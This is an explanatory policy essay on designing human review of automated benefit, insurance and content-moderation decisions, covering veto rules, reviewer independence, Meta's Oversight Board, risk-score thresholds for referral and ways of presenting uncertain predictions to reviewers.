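When reviewers must explain one answer but not the other, the unexplained answer is easier to give. Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends people for enforcement action, including steps towards removal from the UK. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reported in 2024 that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one.

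The training manuals that the group obtained under freedom-of-information law support this, with one qualification. In removal cases, an official who rejects a recommendation must pick a reason from a menu, but a written explanation is optional. The official must also update other Home Office databases so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. An official who accepts a recommendation gives no reason. Staff have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection, so a decision in the migrant's favour can be reversed for longer.

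The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that it sets no targets for either. According to the manuals, the menu is meant to help find faults in the rules and the data, which is a sensible purpose. But an internal evaluation found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, so the department learned less from the answers than it could have. The evaluation also found that staff accepted recommendations at a higher rate than under earlier systems. Privacy International links this to the design, but better recommendations could also have raised the rate.

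Small differences in effort matter most in doubtful cases. Suppose a rejection takes three minutes longer than an acceptance. A reviewer who rejects only the 5 obvious errors in 100 files spends an extra 15 minutes. If she also rejects 25 doubtful files, she spends an extra hour and a half in total, so when she is busy she may talk herself into judging the doubtful files acceptable.

The city could remove this pressure by asking for a short reason whichever way the reviewer decides. It could instead require a reason only for the outcome that hurts the tenant, whether or not the software recommended it. That would make suspending Teresa more work than paying her, and would probably raise both the detection rate and the false-override rate. This is a reasonable choice where a wrongful suspension does far more harm than an overpayment. In either case, the reviewer has to supply the reason herself.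 The ankle-tag tool, by contrast, filled in parts of the review form, including a statement that the tool had already considered whether tagging was proportionate.

### One reviewer or two

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is an approval rule, so if either person has doubts, the deployer can't act on the match. The software picks out faces because they look alike, so one tired person could easily accept a false match.

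The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

For other high-stakes decisions, the EDPS checklist recommends independent checks by more than one person and a documented way to break ties. How the city combines the two opinions matters as much as having both. The table assumes that reviewers examine all 10,000 benefit decisions, that each has a detection rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 2%, and that they make mistakes independently.

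| Rule | Wrong suspensions overridden (of 500) | Correct suspensions overridden (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 | 190 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 420 | 376 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 180 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, a third breaks ties | 324 | 11 |

Under Article 14(5), as in the second row, one objection is enough. A city that required both reviewers to agree before restoring a benefit would protect its budget but catch fewer errors than it would with a single reviewer. A tie-breaker mainly reduces false overrides.

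These gains depend on the two reviewers judging each case independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the city pays for two reviews but gets the results in the first row. The reviewers will also tend to miss the same errors if neither has the payslips.

A second reviewer also uses up capacity. If the city can do 1,000 reviews a month, single reviewers could check 1,000 random files, containing about 50 wrong suspensions, and catch 30 of them. Pairs could check only 500 files, containing about 25 wrong suspensions, and would catch 21 even under the "either can override" rule. The city should therefore use pairs only where it already reviews every case, or where one missed error would be disastrous.

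### Stopping one decision or the whole system

After seeing forty double wage payments in a week, Teresa's reviewer knows that the fault is in the software. The EDPS recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risking reprisals. It adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until the deployer has fixed it.

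Without that authority, the reviewer is in what Olson calls a double bind, in which an operator is responsible for a system but can't take all the actions needed to control it. Olson cites research from several fields that links double binds to poor operation.

The main argument against letting a reviewer halt everything is that the decisions still have to be made after the software stops. If 10,000 decisions a month fall to staff who can handle 1,000, the city needs a default for the other 9,000, just as it does under an approval rule. It can keep paying existing tenants, and it might make provisional payments on new claims, some of which it will never recover.

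The city can limit these drawbacks by making the halt narrow and temporary. The reviewer could switch off only the payroll comparison for tenants whose employer reported no wages the month before. The halt could last two working days unless a manager extends it. A manager who lets it lapse should have to record why, since tenants like Teresa will then start losing their benefit again.

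## Choosing who may veto an individual decision

Teresa's city could give the case veto to the caseworker who handles her file, the caseworker's supervisor, a reviewer in another department, a licensed professional or a panel of outsiders. It could also rely on Teresa to contest the suspension herself.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change the outcome. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if managers ignore her objections by default. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the case, the system and the effects of stepping in. The third is self-control, the freedom to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which an exhausted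 or bored reviewer may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to prevent harm while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker with 50 seconds per file can't find out about Teresa's late wages, so the city can't fairly blame the caseworker for overlooking them.

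Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions by argument rather than by measuring reviewers' results, and they do not specify how much of each is enough. The table applies the conditions to a benefits office and adds two more, speed and independence from the deployer. The ratings are judgments about a typical office, and a city could improve many of them.

| Who holds the veto | Power to intervene | Information | Freedom to act | Intentions | Independence | Speed |
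|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One case | Good, if she has time | Low | Mixed | None | Hours |
| Supervisor | Several cases, sometimes the system | Mostly second-hand | Medium | Savings targets may interfere | None | Days |
| Reviewer in another department | One case, if her ruling is final | The file, plus any calls she makes | Fairly high | Good | Some | Days |
| Licensed professional | One case, if the law requires her approval | Excellent within her field | Fairly high | Good, but the deployer pays her | Some | Days |
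| Affected person | Can only start a review | Excellent on her own life, poor on the software | Depends on time and help | Wants to win | Full | Starts when she notices |
| Outside panel | One case, if the deployer has to obey | Whatever the deployer hands over | High | Depends on who appoints it | High | Weeks or months |

### Officials inside the organisation

The caseworker can act fastest, since she can ring the hotel in the morning and restore the benefit before lunch. Her main weakness is that she has little freedom to overrule the software. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the software turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. She can blame the software if she confirms a wrongful suspension, but not if she restores the benefit of a tenant who is cheating.

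Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but may also avoid overrides that she thinks she couldn't justify in a report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, suggests that a motivating and satisfying job could make a reviewer more likely to have good intentions, though such a job can't stop someone with a conflict of interest from acting on it.

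A supervisor has more authority and is more likely to notice forty double wage payments in a week, but she usually also answers for the unit's backlog and budget. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also watch for unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both jobs well. A supervisor with a savings target has the same problem whenever she restores a benefit.

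A reviewer in another department has no such target, which makes her the best of the three for cases that can wait a day or two. But she still works for the city, and some reviewers in experiments have put their employer's interests first. She may also trust the software too much. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on experiments in which people gave algorithms' advice more weight than other people's. The effect weakened when they compared the advice with their own judgement. Laux infers that an untrained reviewer settling a disagreement between software and a colleague may be especially likely to side with the software. Nobody tested that situation directly, but the risk is another reason to hide the score until she has read the payslips.

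### Physicians and other licensed professionals

Some US states now allow only medical professionals to issue certain insurance denials. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and use independent medical judgement.

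These are one-way approval rules, since an insurer's software can still approve a treatment by itself.

A licence mainly improves the reviewer's access to information. Sterz and colleagues point out that physicians with substantial expertise in diagnosing a disease are better able to notice when a system misdiagnoses it. That advantage depends on the specialism, since a dermatologist may be no better than a careful layperson at judging whether a patient needs spinal surgery. California's requirement that the reviewer be competent in the clinical issue is therefore at least as important as the licence. A licence also gives the reviewer professional duties that her employer didn't set and can't waive.

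The insurer still pays the reviewer who signs a denial, though, and a rule about who signs doesn't ensure that she reads the file, as insurers' own review practices have shown. The state laws also don't cover many patients, because under federal law, state insurance rules largely don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

Courts may try something similar. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines what would happen if judges who use decision-support software also oversaw it under the EU's AI Act. A judge has far more protection from her employer than a caseworker does. But she would be checking a tool she also relies on, the kind of double role that worries Sterz and colleagues.

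A professional licence would not help someone review Teresa's case, which depends on when a hotel paid its staff. A physician would be a better choice if the city used software to judge whether tenants were too ill to work.

### The person affected

Teresa knew about the double payment before anyone in the benefits office did, and nobody has a stronger motive to correct the error. But she can't have the final say, because a tenant who was cheating would have the same motive. A right to contest therefore works best when it sends the case and the missing facts to somebody else to decide.

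The deployer's power to choose the reviewer is the weak point. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, observes that people who use their right to human review cannot influence its quality. She proposes that deployers set standards for their reviewers' qualifications and skills, assess their performance, and tell people how the human and the software share the decision.

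Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, are more pessimistic about the individual right. They describe the EU's original version, from 1995, as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent. They would treat human review mainly as something the deployer must organise and prove, whether or not anybody complains. Regulators do sometimes enforce the individual right. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not given its riders the required safeguards against automated decisions. However, the riders needed a regulator to get that result, and a regulator is unlikely to act within the week Teresa has.

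### Planning for reviewers who fail

Any reviewer may turn out to be incompetent or badly motivated, so Laux proposes designing the institution on the assumption that some will be. He calls this institutionalised distrust. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against misconduct by officials. Laux condenses Sztompka's list of democratic devices into six principles for people who oversee AI, mainly in the public sector.

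Under the principle of justification, Teresa's city would have to give reasons for using the software and evidence that its reviewers can do their job. Periodical mandates would limit how long an outside auditor serves, so that she isn't lenient with the city to win the next contract. Collective decisions would spread the veto among several people, as a jury does, in case one of them is corrupt. Limiting the competence of institutions would stop a single oversight body from gaining too much power. Justiciability and accountability would let Teresa appeal a reviewer's ruling, and perhaps claim damages if the reviewer was negligent. Transparency would mean publishing how the reviewers work and how they perform in tests.

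The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes her experience with her, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can also amplify their members' errors instead of correcting them. Laux thinks two people almost always gain little from pooling their judgement, and would add a third if the aim is better decisions. The earlier calculation for Teresa's city also supported adding a third reviewer to break ties.

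Laux expects all six principles to curb bad incentives, but he is much less sure that rotation, group decisions or limits on institutions will make overseers more competent. A city that adopts the principles still needs to train and pay its reviewers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known outside panel with a binding veto over individual cases is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions made by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta relies heavily on software to decide which posts break its rules, and the board has reviewed a selection of those decisions since 2020. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil-society figures, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

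A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board chooses which ones to hear, and Laux notes that panels of five members review them. The Board judges whether Meta followed its own policies, its values and its human rights commitments, and Meta has to obey the ruling unless doing so could break the law.

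In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, including 8 referrals from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, although some decisions cover several posts. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that in February 2024 alone Meta itself received more than 7 million appeals from users whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. That is more than twelve times the number of appeals the Board received in the whole year.

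If a similar panel in Teresa's city decided 65 cases a year and reversed a wrongful suspension in every one, it would correct about 1% of the city's 6,000 errors.

The annual report doesn't give the share of decisions that the Board overturned, but we can work out a minimum. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues these when Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected a case. So Meta abandoned its original position in at least 48% of the decisions. This is weak evidence of Meta's overall error rate, because the Board doesn't pick its cases at random. But it does suggest that many of the errors were easy to see once somebody at Meta had a reason to look again.

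In some cases, perhaps no person had reviewed the content. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports on a doctored video ridiculing a Muslim activist who had been talking about menstrual health. Meta had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal, and in September 2026 the Board ordered it to remove the video.

Disabled accounts are a newer part of the Board's work. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), a Meta publication, announced the first review of how the company disables them. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports that the Board upheld a ban on an Instagram account with 70,000 followers that had posted threats against a journalist, but criticised the process as opaque and inconsistent. The Board received more than 750 public comments, and users complained of automatic bans without explanation or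 human involvement.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of the Board, recommends the Board's model to companies that build advanced AI. It calls for independent members, fixed terms that end early only for cause, standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, published decisions with reasons, and funding that the company can't take back. The Board has several of these protections. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, so it can't withdraw money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. A further $30 million has funded the trust through 2027, but Meta could decline to pay for later years.

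Yoshino and Lemos concede that the Board is far from perfect, but write that Meta has adopted, in whole or in part, roughly 75% of its nonbinding recommendations. According to the annual report, however, published evidence by August 2025 showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 of 317 recommendations and partly carried out another 47, about a third in total. The share gets near 75% only when the Board also counts recommendations in progress and those that Meta says it has carried out or was already following.

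Outside critics focus on scale and speed. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* credits the Board with some good work but complains that it hears disappointingly few cases, can take most of a year to decide one, and remains unknown to most users. The Board has an expedited procedure for emergencies, which it used for two decisions in 2024. It also admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, so its access to information is weaker than its freedom to act. Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) is sceptical of the experiment but accepts that the Board has achieved meaningful independence and real reforms.

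An outside panel can handle more cases. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and more than half were eligible. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But its rulings don't bind the platforms. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, by the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the rulings to which it had responded. The Board can compel Meta, but only in a few cases. A benefits panel would need that power as well as the Centre's capacity, and would have to rule within days.

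### Should civil-society representatives decide cases?

Some members of Meta's Oversight Board come from civil society, but their job is to apply Meta's rules and human rights standards, not to speak for the people whose posts they judge. An officer of a tenants' association who held a veto over individual cases would have to apply the relevant rules and also speak for the tenants affected, so the Board's example doesn't settle who should hold such a veto.

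The strongest argument for giving the civil-society representative a vote is her independence. She has no benefits budget to protect and no manager in the city to please. Without a vote, outsiders are easy to ignore. The EDPS notes that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

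A representative may also recognise things that officials miss. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* describes a Brazilian post that celebrated older lesbian couples and used the word "sapatão", an old slur that many lesbians have reclaimed. Meta's rules allow such uses, but its reviewers concentrated on one image instead of the whole post, which they removed as hate speech. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case. Somebody from a Brazilian lesbian organisation would probably have understood the post at once, just as a tenants' adviser might know which hotels pay late. This is a weaker argument for a veto, however, because an official could get the same knowledge by asking the adviser.

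Confidentiality is a serious but manageable objection. Teresa's file contains her wages and perhaps her medical history, and she may not want a neighbour from the tenants' association to read it. The Oversight Board's *Data Policy* (2026) is one precedent for written rules on the information used to decide appeals. The city could require Teresa's consent, bind the representative to secrecy and exclude anyone who knows her. If it redacts the file, it should leave enough for the representative to judge the case. A lack of expertise is also manageable, since the city can teach a representative the benefit rules or seat her beside someone who knows them.

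The volume of files is harder to deal with. If three representatives each read the same 1,000 files a month, at 20 minutes a file, they would spend 1,000 hours a month in total. A small charity could do that only if somebody paid for it, and if the city paid, the charity would lose some of its independence. The deployer may also start to treat the charity's silence as approval. Infostart reports that Meta defended leaving up a fake video of a Scottish politician partly because none of its "trusted partners", a network that includes charities and human rights researchers, had flagged it.

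The most difficult objection is that people would be treated unequally. Suppose representatives override 10% of correct suspensions and officials override 2%. Two tenants with the same undeclared income then have very different chances of keeping money they aren't entitled to, depending on who reviews their case. Representatives from a tenants' association might also favour its members, or find it painful to rule against them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, an advocate's intentions don't fit the role of a judge. Assigning cases at random and giving all reviewers the same written rules would reduce the unfairness, but the conflict between the two roles would remain.

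For these reasons a civil-society representative shouldn't hold the ordinary case veto alone. She would be more useful on a three-member panel for contested suspensions, alongside an official from another department and an independent chair who knows benefits law. Any member could pause a suspension, but cancelling it would take two votes, and the benefit would continue until the panel ruled. Fixed terms and money that the city can't withdraw would protect her independence. If 100 tenants a month contested their suspensions, the panel would need about 100 hours of its members' time, which is manageable. The caseworker could still restore Teresa's benefit on the first morning. The panel wouldn't help tenants who never contest, so the city would still have to decide which of their files an official should review.

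## Setting the risk score that sends a case to a human

When a tenant doesn't contest her suspension, the city has to decide whether a reviewer should open her file. Its reviewers can handle 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly decisions. To choose which ones to review, the city needs to know when a review does more good than harm.

### When a review is worth doing

Let p be the chance that the software's decision about a tenant is wrong. H is the harm if a wrong decision stands, K is the harm of overriding a correct one, and c is the cost of the review. As before, d is the reviewer's detection rate and f is her false-override rate.

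A review prevents harm only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its expected benefit is p·d·H. It does harm if the decision is correct and she overrides it anyway, which has an expected cost of (1 − p)·f·K. The city pays c either way. The review is therefore worth doing when

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·K + c

Solving for p gives the trigger, p*, which is the chance of error at which a review breaks even:

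p* = (f·K + c) / (d·H + f·K)

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, and the city counts a wrongful suspension as a loss of 100 units and a payment to a tenant who isn't entitled to it as a loss of 20. Its reviewers override 10% of correct decisions. If they also detect half of the wrong ones, p* is 3/52, or about 5.8%. If they detect only a tenth, p* is 3/12, or 25%.

Fewer cases are worth sending to a weak reviewer, because she takes as long and overrides as many correct decisions as a good one but prevents less harm. Her reviews are worthwhile only where errors are common.

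Teresa's score of 95% implies a 5% chance that her suspension is wrong, so her file falls just short of the 5.8% trigger. But H shouldn't be the same for every tenant. If Teresa could lose her home, and the city therefore sets H at 200 units instead of 100, the trigger for her file drops to 2.9% and a reviewer should open it.

### When the city shouldn't suspend at all

Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to test a patient. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 and 1980. The test corresponds to the reviewer, its sensitivity to d, its false-positive rate to f, and its cost and risks to c. With those substitutions, the formula for the lowest probability of disease that justifies a test is the same as the formula for p*.

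Doctors also have an upper threshold, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes as the probability at which a doctor has no preference between doing another test and starting treatment. Above it, she should treat the patient straight away.

For the city, the equivalent of treating without a test is cancelling the suspension without a review. This becomes the better choice when p is above

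((1 − f)·K − c) / ((1 − d)·H + (1 − f)·K)

With the better reviewers, that comes to 17/68, or 25%. The city should let a suspension stand if the chance of error is below 5.8%, review it between 5.8% and 25%, and drop it above 25%.

With the weak reviewers, the upper threshold is about 16%, which is lower than their p* of 25%, so review is never the best option, whatever the probability of error. These reviewers override 10% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones, which is no better than choosing at random. The city would do better to let suspensions that are probably correct stand and cancel the doubtful ones automatically.

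### Rights that the calculation can't trade away

The formula allows many small costs to outweigh one serious harm. If reviewers' wages rose, or the city became more worried about overpayments, p* would rise, and some tenants would lose their reviews even though the harm to them hadn't changed.

Legal rights limit a deployer's discretion. A bank that relies on the GDPR's contract exception must provide a human reviewer when a refused borrower asks for one, however small the chance of error. In the UK, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that the law allows no defence that such treatment was justified, apart from narrow statutory exceptions. If the city's software suspended tenants because of their race, the city couldn't argue that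 correcting this would cost too much.

The city should therefore set aside enough capacity for legally guaranteed reviews and irreversible decisions, and use p* to allocate the rest. Where the law entitles a tenant to a review, the city should respond to a low d by giving the reviewer more time and better documents rather than withdrawing the review.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose all 10,000 decisions are suspensions, and the city chooses its 1,000 files well enough that they contain 200 of the 500 errors. With a d of 50% and an f of 10%, its reviewers stop 100 wrongful suspensions but also override 80 of the 800 correct ones. The other 400 wrongful suspensions go ahead, 100 because reviewers missed the error and 300 because nobody opened the file.

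The reviews only reduce the total number of mistakes from 500 to 480, but they are still worthwhile because the city considers a wrongful suspension five times as bad as an overpayment. They prevent 10,000 units of harm, cause 1,600 and cost 1,000, for a net gain of 7,400.

That gain depends on which files the city picks and how good its reviewers are. If the city picked 1,000 files at random, they would contain only about 50 errors. Reviewers would stop 25 and create 95 new ones, a net loss of 400 units. If the city chose the files well but its reviewers had a d of 10%, they would stop 20 errors and create 80, a net loss of 600 units. Raising d from 10% to 50% would therefore be worth 8,000 units a month, eight times what the reviews cost.

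Suppose 3,000 files have a chance of error between 5.8% and 25%, and the city can review only 1,000. It has to choose the files where a review would help most, even though the other 2,000 are also worth reviewing.

A backlog also raises the trigger, because each new file delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to pass cases to a limited number of experts, and treats the burden of each referral as varying with the state of the system. If a full queue raised c from 1 to 5 in Teresa's city, p* would rise from 5.8% to 13.5%. This makes sense for the office as a whole, but two tenants with identical files could then be treated differently because one was suspended in a busy week.

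### Four ways to choose the files

The city doesn't know p for each file, so it needs something it can observe.

If the risk scores are calibrated, a city that sent only the highest-scoring cases to a human would review the suspensions least likely to be wrong. A suspension scored at 95% has a 5% chance of being an error, compared with 20% for one scored at 80%.

A case risk score works better when only a high score can lead to a refusal. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an employee examines each high-risk request and decides whether to pay it, so the software never refuses anyone by itself. The employee doesn't see the score. She also gets some randomly chosen requests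 and isn't told which ones the model picked, so she can't treat a referral as evidence of fraud. The median delay for legitimate requests the model flagged was one day.

Random selection finds few errors, but it is the only one of these triggers that shows what the others miss. The DWP used its random group to estimate that the model was about three times as effective as chance at identifying fraud risk. Teresa's city could reserve 100 of its 1,000 monthly reviews for random files. A month's files would contain only about five errors, too few to reveal much, but a year's 1,200 files would contain about 60.

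The city can also give priority to tenants with the most to lose. Suppose one tenant faces eviction, so H is 200, and the chance of error is 5%. Another has savings and could manage a month without the benefit, so H is 40, and the chance of error is 10%. The expected net benefit of review is 2.1 units for the first file and −0.8 for the second, even though the second suspension is twice as likely to be wrong.

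The fourth option is the uncertainty score, and the table compares it with the other three.

| Trigger | Would it select Teresa's file? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High case risk score | Yes, if set at 90% | Selects the suspensions most likely to be correct |
| High uncertainty | No | Misses confident errors |
| Severe effect | Yes, if the city knows her rent is due | Needs information about each household |
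| Random selection | One chance in ten | Finds few errors |

The best approach is to combine them. The city could estimate p from the results of past reviews and appeals, estimate H from the tenant's circumstances, and keep a random sample as a check. Past reviews might show, for example, that the software is wrong in 160 of the 200 monthly cases (80%) where a tenant has no wages one month and double wages the next. The city should then stop the software from suspending anyone on that evidence, which would protect Teresa without spending reviewers' time on these files.

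### What an uncertainty trigger catches

Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy. If q is the predicted probability of one of two outcomes, the entropy in bits is

−q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

A prediction's entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when q, the predicted probability, is 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 bits sends predictions between about 0.32 and 0.68 to a reviewer. The tenant with a 52% score has an entropy of almost 1 bit, so his file is reviewed. Teresa's 95% score has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so her suspension goes ahead. To have her case reviewed, the city would have to lower the threshold to 0.28 bits, which would also send every other case with a score from 5% to 95% to a reviewer.

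An uncertainty trigger can also send reviewers files that don't need a review. If the software proposed suspending payments to the tenant with the 52% score, the chance of error would be 48%, far above the 25% at which the city should drop the suspension. A review would have an expected net benefit of about 22 units, compared with about 38 for dropping the suspension without a review. Uncertainty is a more useful trigger when a mistake in either direction does similar harm, or when the reviewer can find evidence that settles the question.

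### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method that trains a model to compare the reviewer's likely performance on a case with the software's, which an uncertainty trigger does not do. It grew out of work on classifiers that could decline to answer, which dates to 1957. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the basic rule, which is to pass a case to the expert if she is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

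This could help Teresa. Suppose past cases show that the software is right for 80% of tenants with irregular wages, and caseworkers who see their payslips are right for 98%. A deferral system could learn to send those files to a caseworker even when the software's score is 95%. It can learn this only if the city has recorded enough such cases and knows the correct answers. The basic rule also counts all errors equally and ignores the cost of a review, so the city would have to add H, K and c.

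Most of these systems assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their own method estimates the expert's current reliability from the time of day and her recent record, and sends her fewer cases when she is likely to make mistakes.

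They tested it with simulated experts. For an image-sorting task, they modelled these experts on how three real people's accuracy had changed over a session, and it raised the combined accuracy of human and model by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a standard deferral system. The gains were similar when they replayed the three people's actual answers, though the smallest could have been chance. It also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test they had exaggerated the expert's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

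Most of the improvement on images came from the time pattern. The system lost at most 0.36 points without any feedback about the expert's recent answers. A benefits office might therefore get much of the gain from a sensible rota, without recording each caseworker's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff.

The problem is more serious if the expert is also the safeguard. When the software rates her as unreliable, it decides more cases alone. It then gets less feedback about her, so it may not detect when she recovers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) partly solves this by setting upper and lower limits on the human's workload. The lower limit stops the software from taking over completely. For a veto, the city should also give a tired reviewer a break or have a colleague replace her, so that tenants don't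 lose protection when she is tired.

### Hiding an uncertain prediction or adding a warning

Once an uncertain file reaches a reviewer, the city has to decide whether to show her the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues compare selective abstention, which withholds the prediction, and selective friction, which shows it alongside a yellow flag warning of the uncertainty.

Withholding a bad prediction should protect the reviewer from automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians, who read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. They first worked alone. Some then saw all of an AI model's predictions. For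 others, the model withheld predictions likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

The table gives the results for the conditions on which the model was likely to mislead them.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients treated unnecessarily | Patients left untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
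| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left more sick patients untreated than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to decide without them, and would let some confident errors through.

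An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found a clearer benefit. People working with wildlife conservation data judged better when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that those people saw either the whole prediction or none of it, whereas the clinicians in their own study saw predictions for some conditions and not for others. A benefits office that withholds a score should therefore withhold everything the software concluded about that tenant. It could also copy the DWP and hide the score in every file, so that reviewers can't infer anything from its absence.

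A reviewer may ignore a yellow flag or treat it as a reason to distrust the person. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about a lender who sees an uncertain prediction that an applicant will repay and refuses the loan anyway. If lenders do this more often to applicants from a minority, the flag harms the people it was supposed to protect. A one-way veto would prevent this, because the reviewer could use the flag to approve a loan but not to refuse one.

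### Why uncertainty falls unevenly

Lenders have less data on some groups than on others. People whom banks turned away in the past may have short or patchy credit histories, so a model's predictions about them tend to be less certain. If uncertain cases go to manual review, more of these applicants end up there, where they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that declining to predict in uncertain cases generally improves a model's average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The method worked better with models that were already equally accurate for every group.

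Sargeant and colleagues think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because a person's entropy score depends on many things besides their race or sex. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

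Selective abstention is hard to defend on that test. It puts some people through a slower and less consistent process, and it discards a prediction that might have helped. The deployer would have to show that recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups or using a yellow flag would not have been enough. Selective friction keeps everyone in the same process, so Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally preferable. They don't claim that it leads to better decisions, and the conservation experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. Friction could also fail the test if reviewers' responses to the flag harmed a protected group.

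Public bodies also have a duty to look for such effects. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body should ask about calibration within groups before it buys a system.

### When the same score means different things

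Scores can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 tenants in Teresa's city score 95%, and the city is in fact overpaying 950 of them. It is overpaying 97% of the 900 with steady salaries, but only 77% of the 100 who work irregular shifts. The shift workers' chance of a wrongful suspension is therefore 23%, about four times the 5.8% trigger, even though they have the same 95% score as the other tenants.

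The city could recalibrate the scores for shift workers or send more of their files to reviewers. Shift work isn't a protected characteristic, so either option would be legally straightforward. Setting a different threshold for each race or sex would be riskier, since that could itself be direct discrimination.

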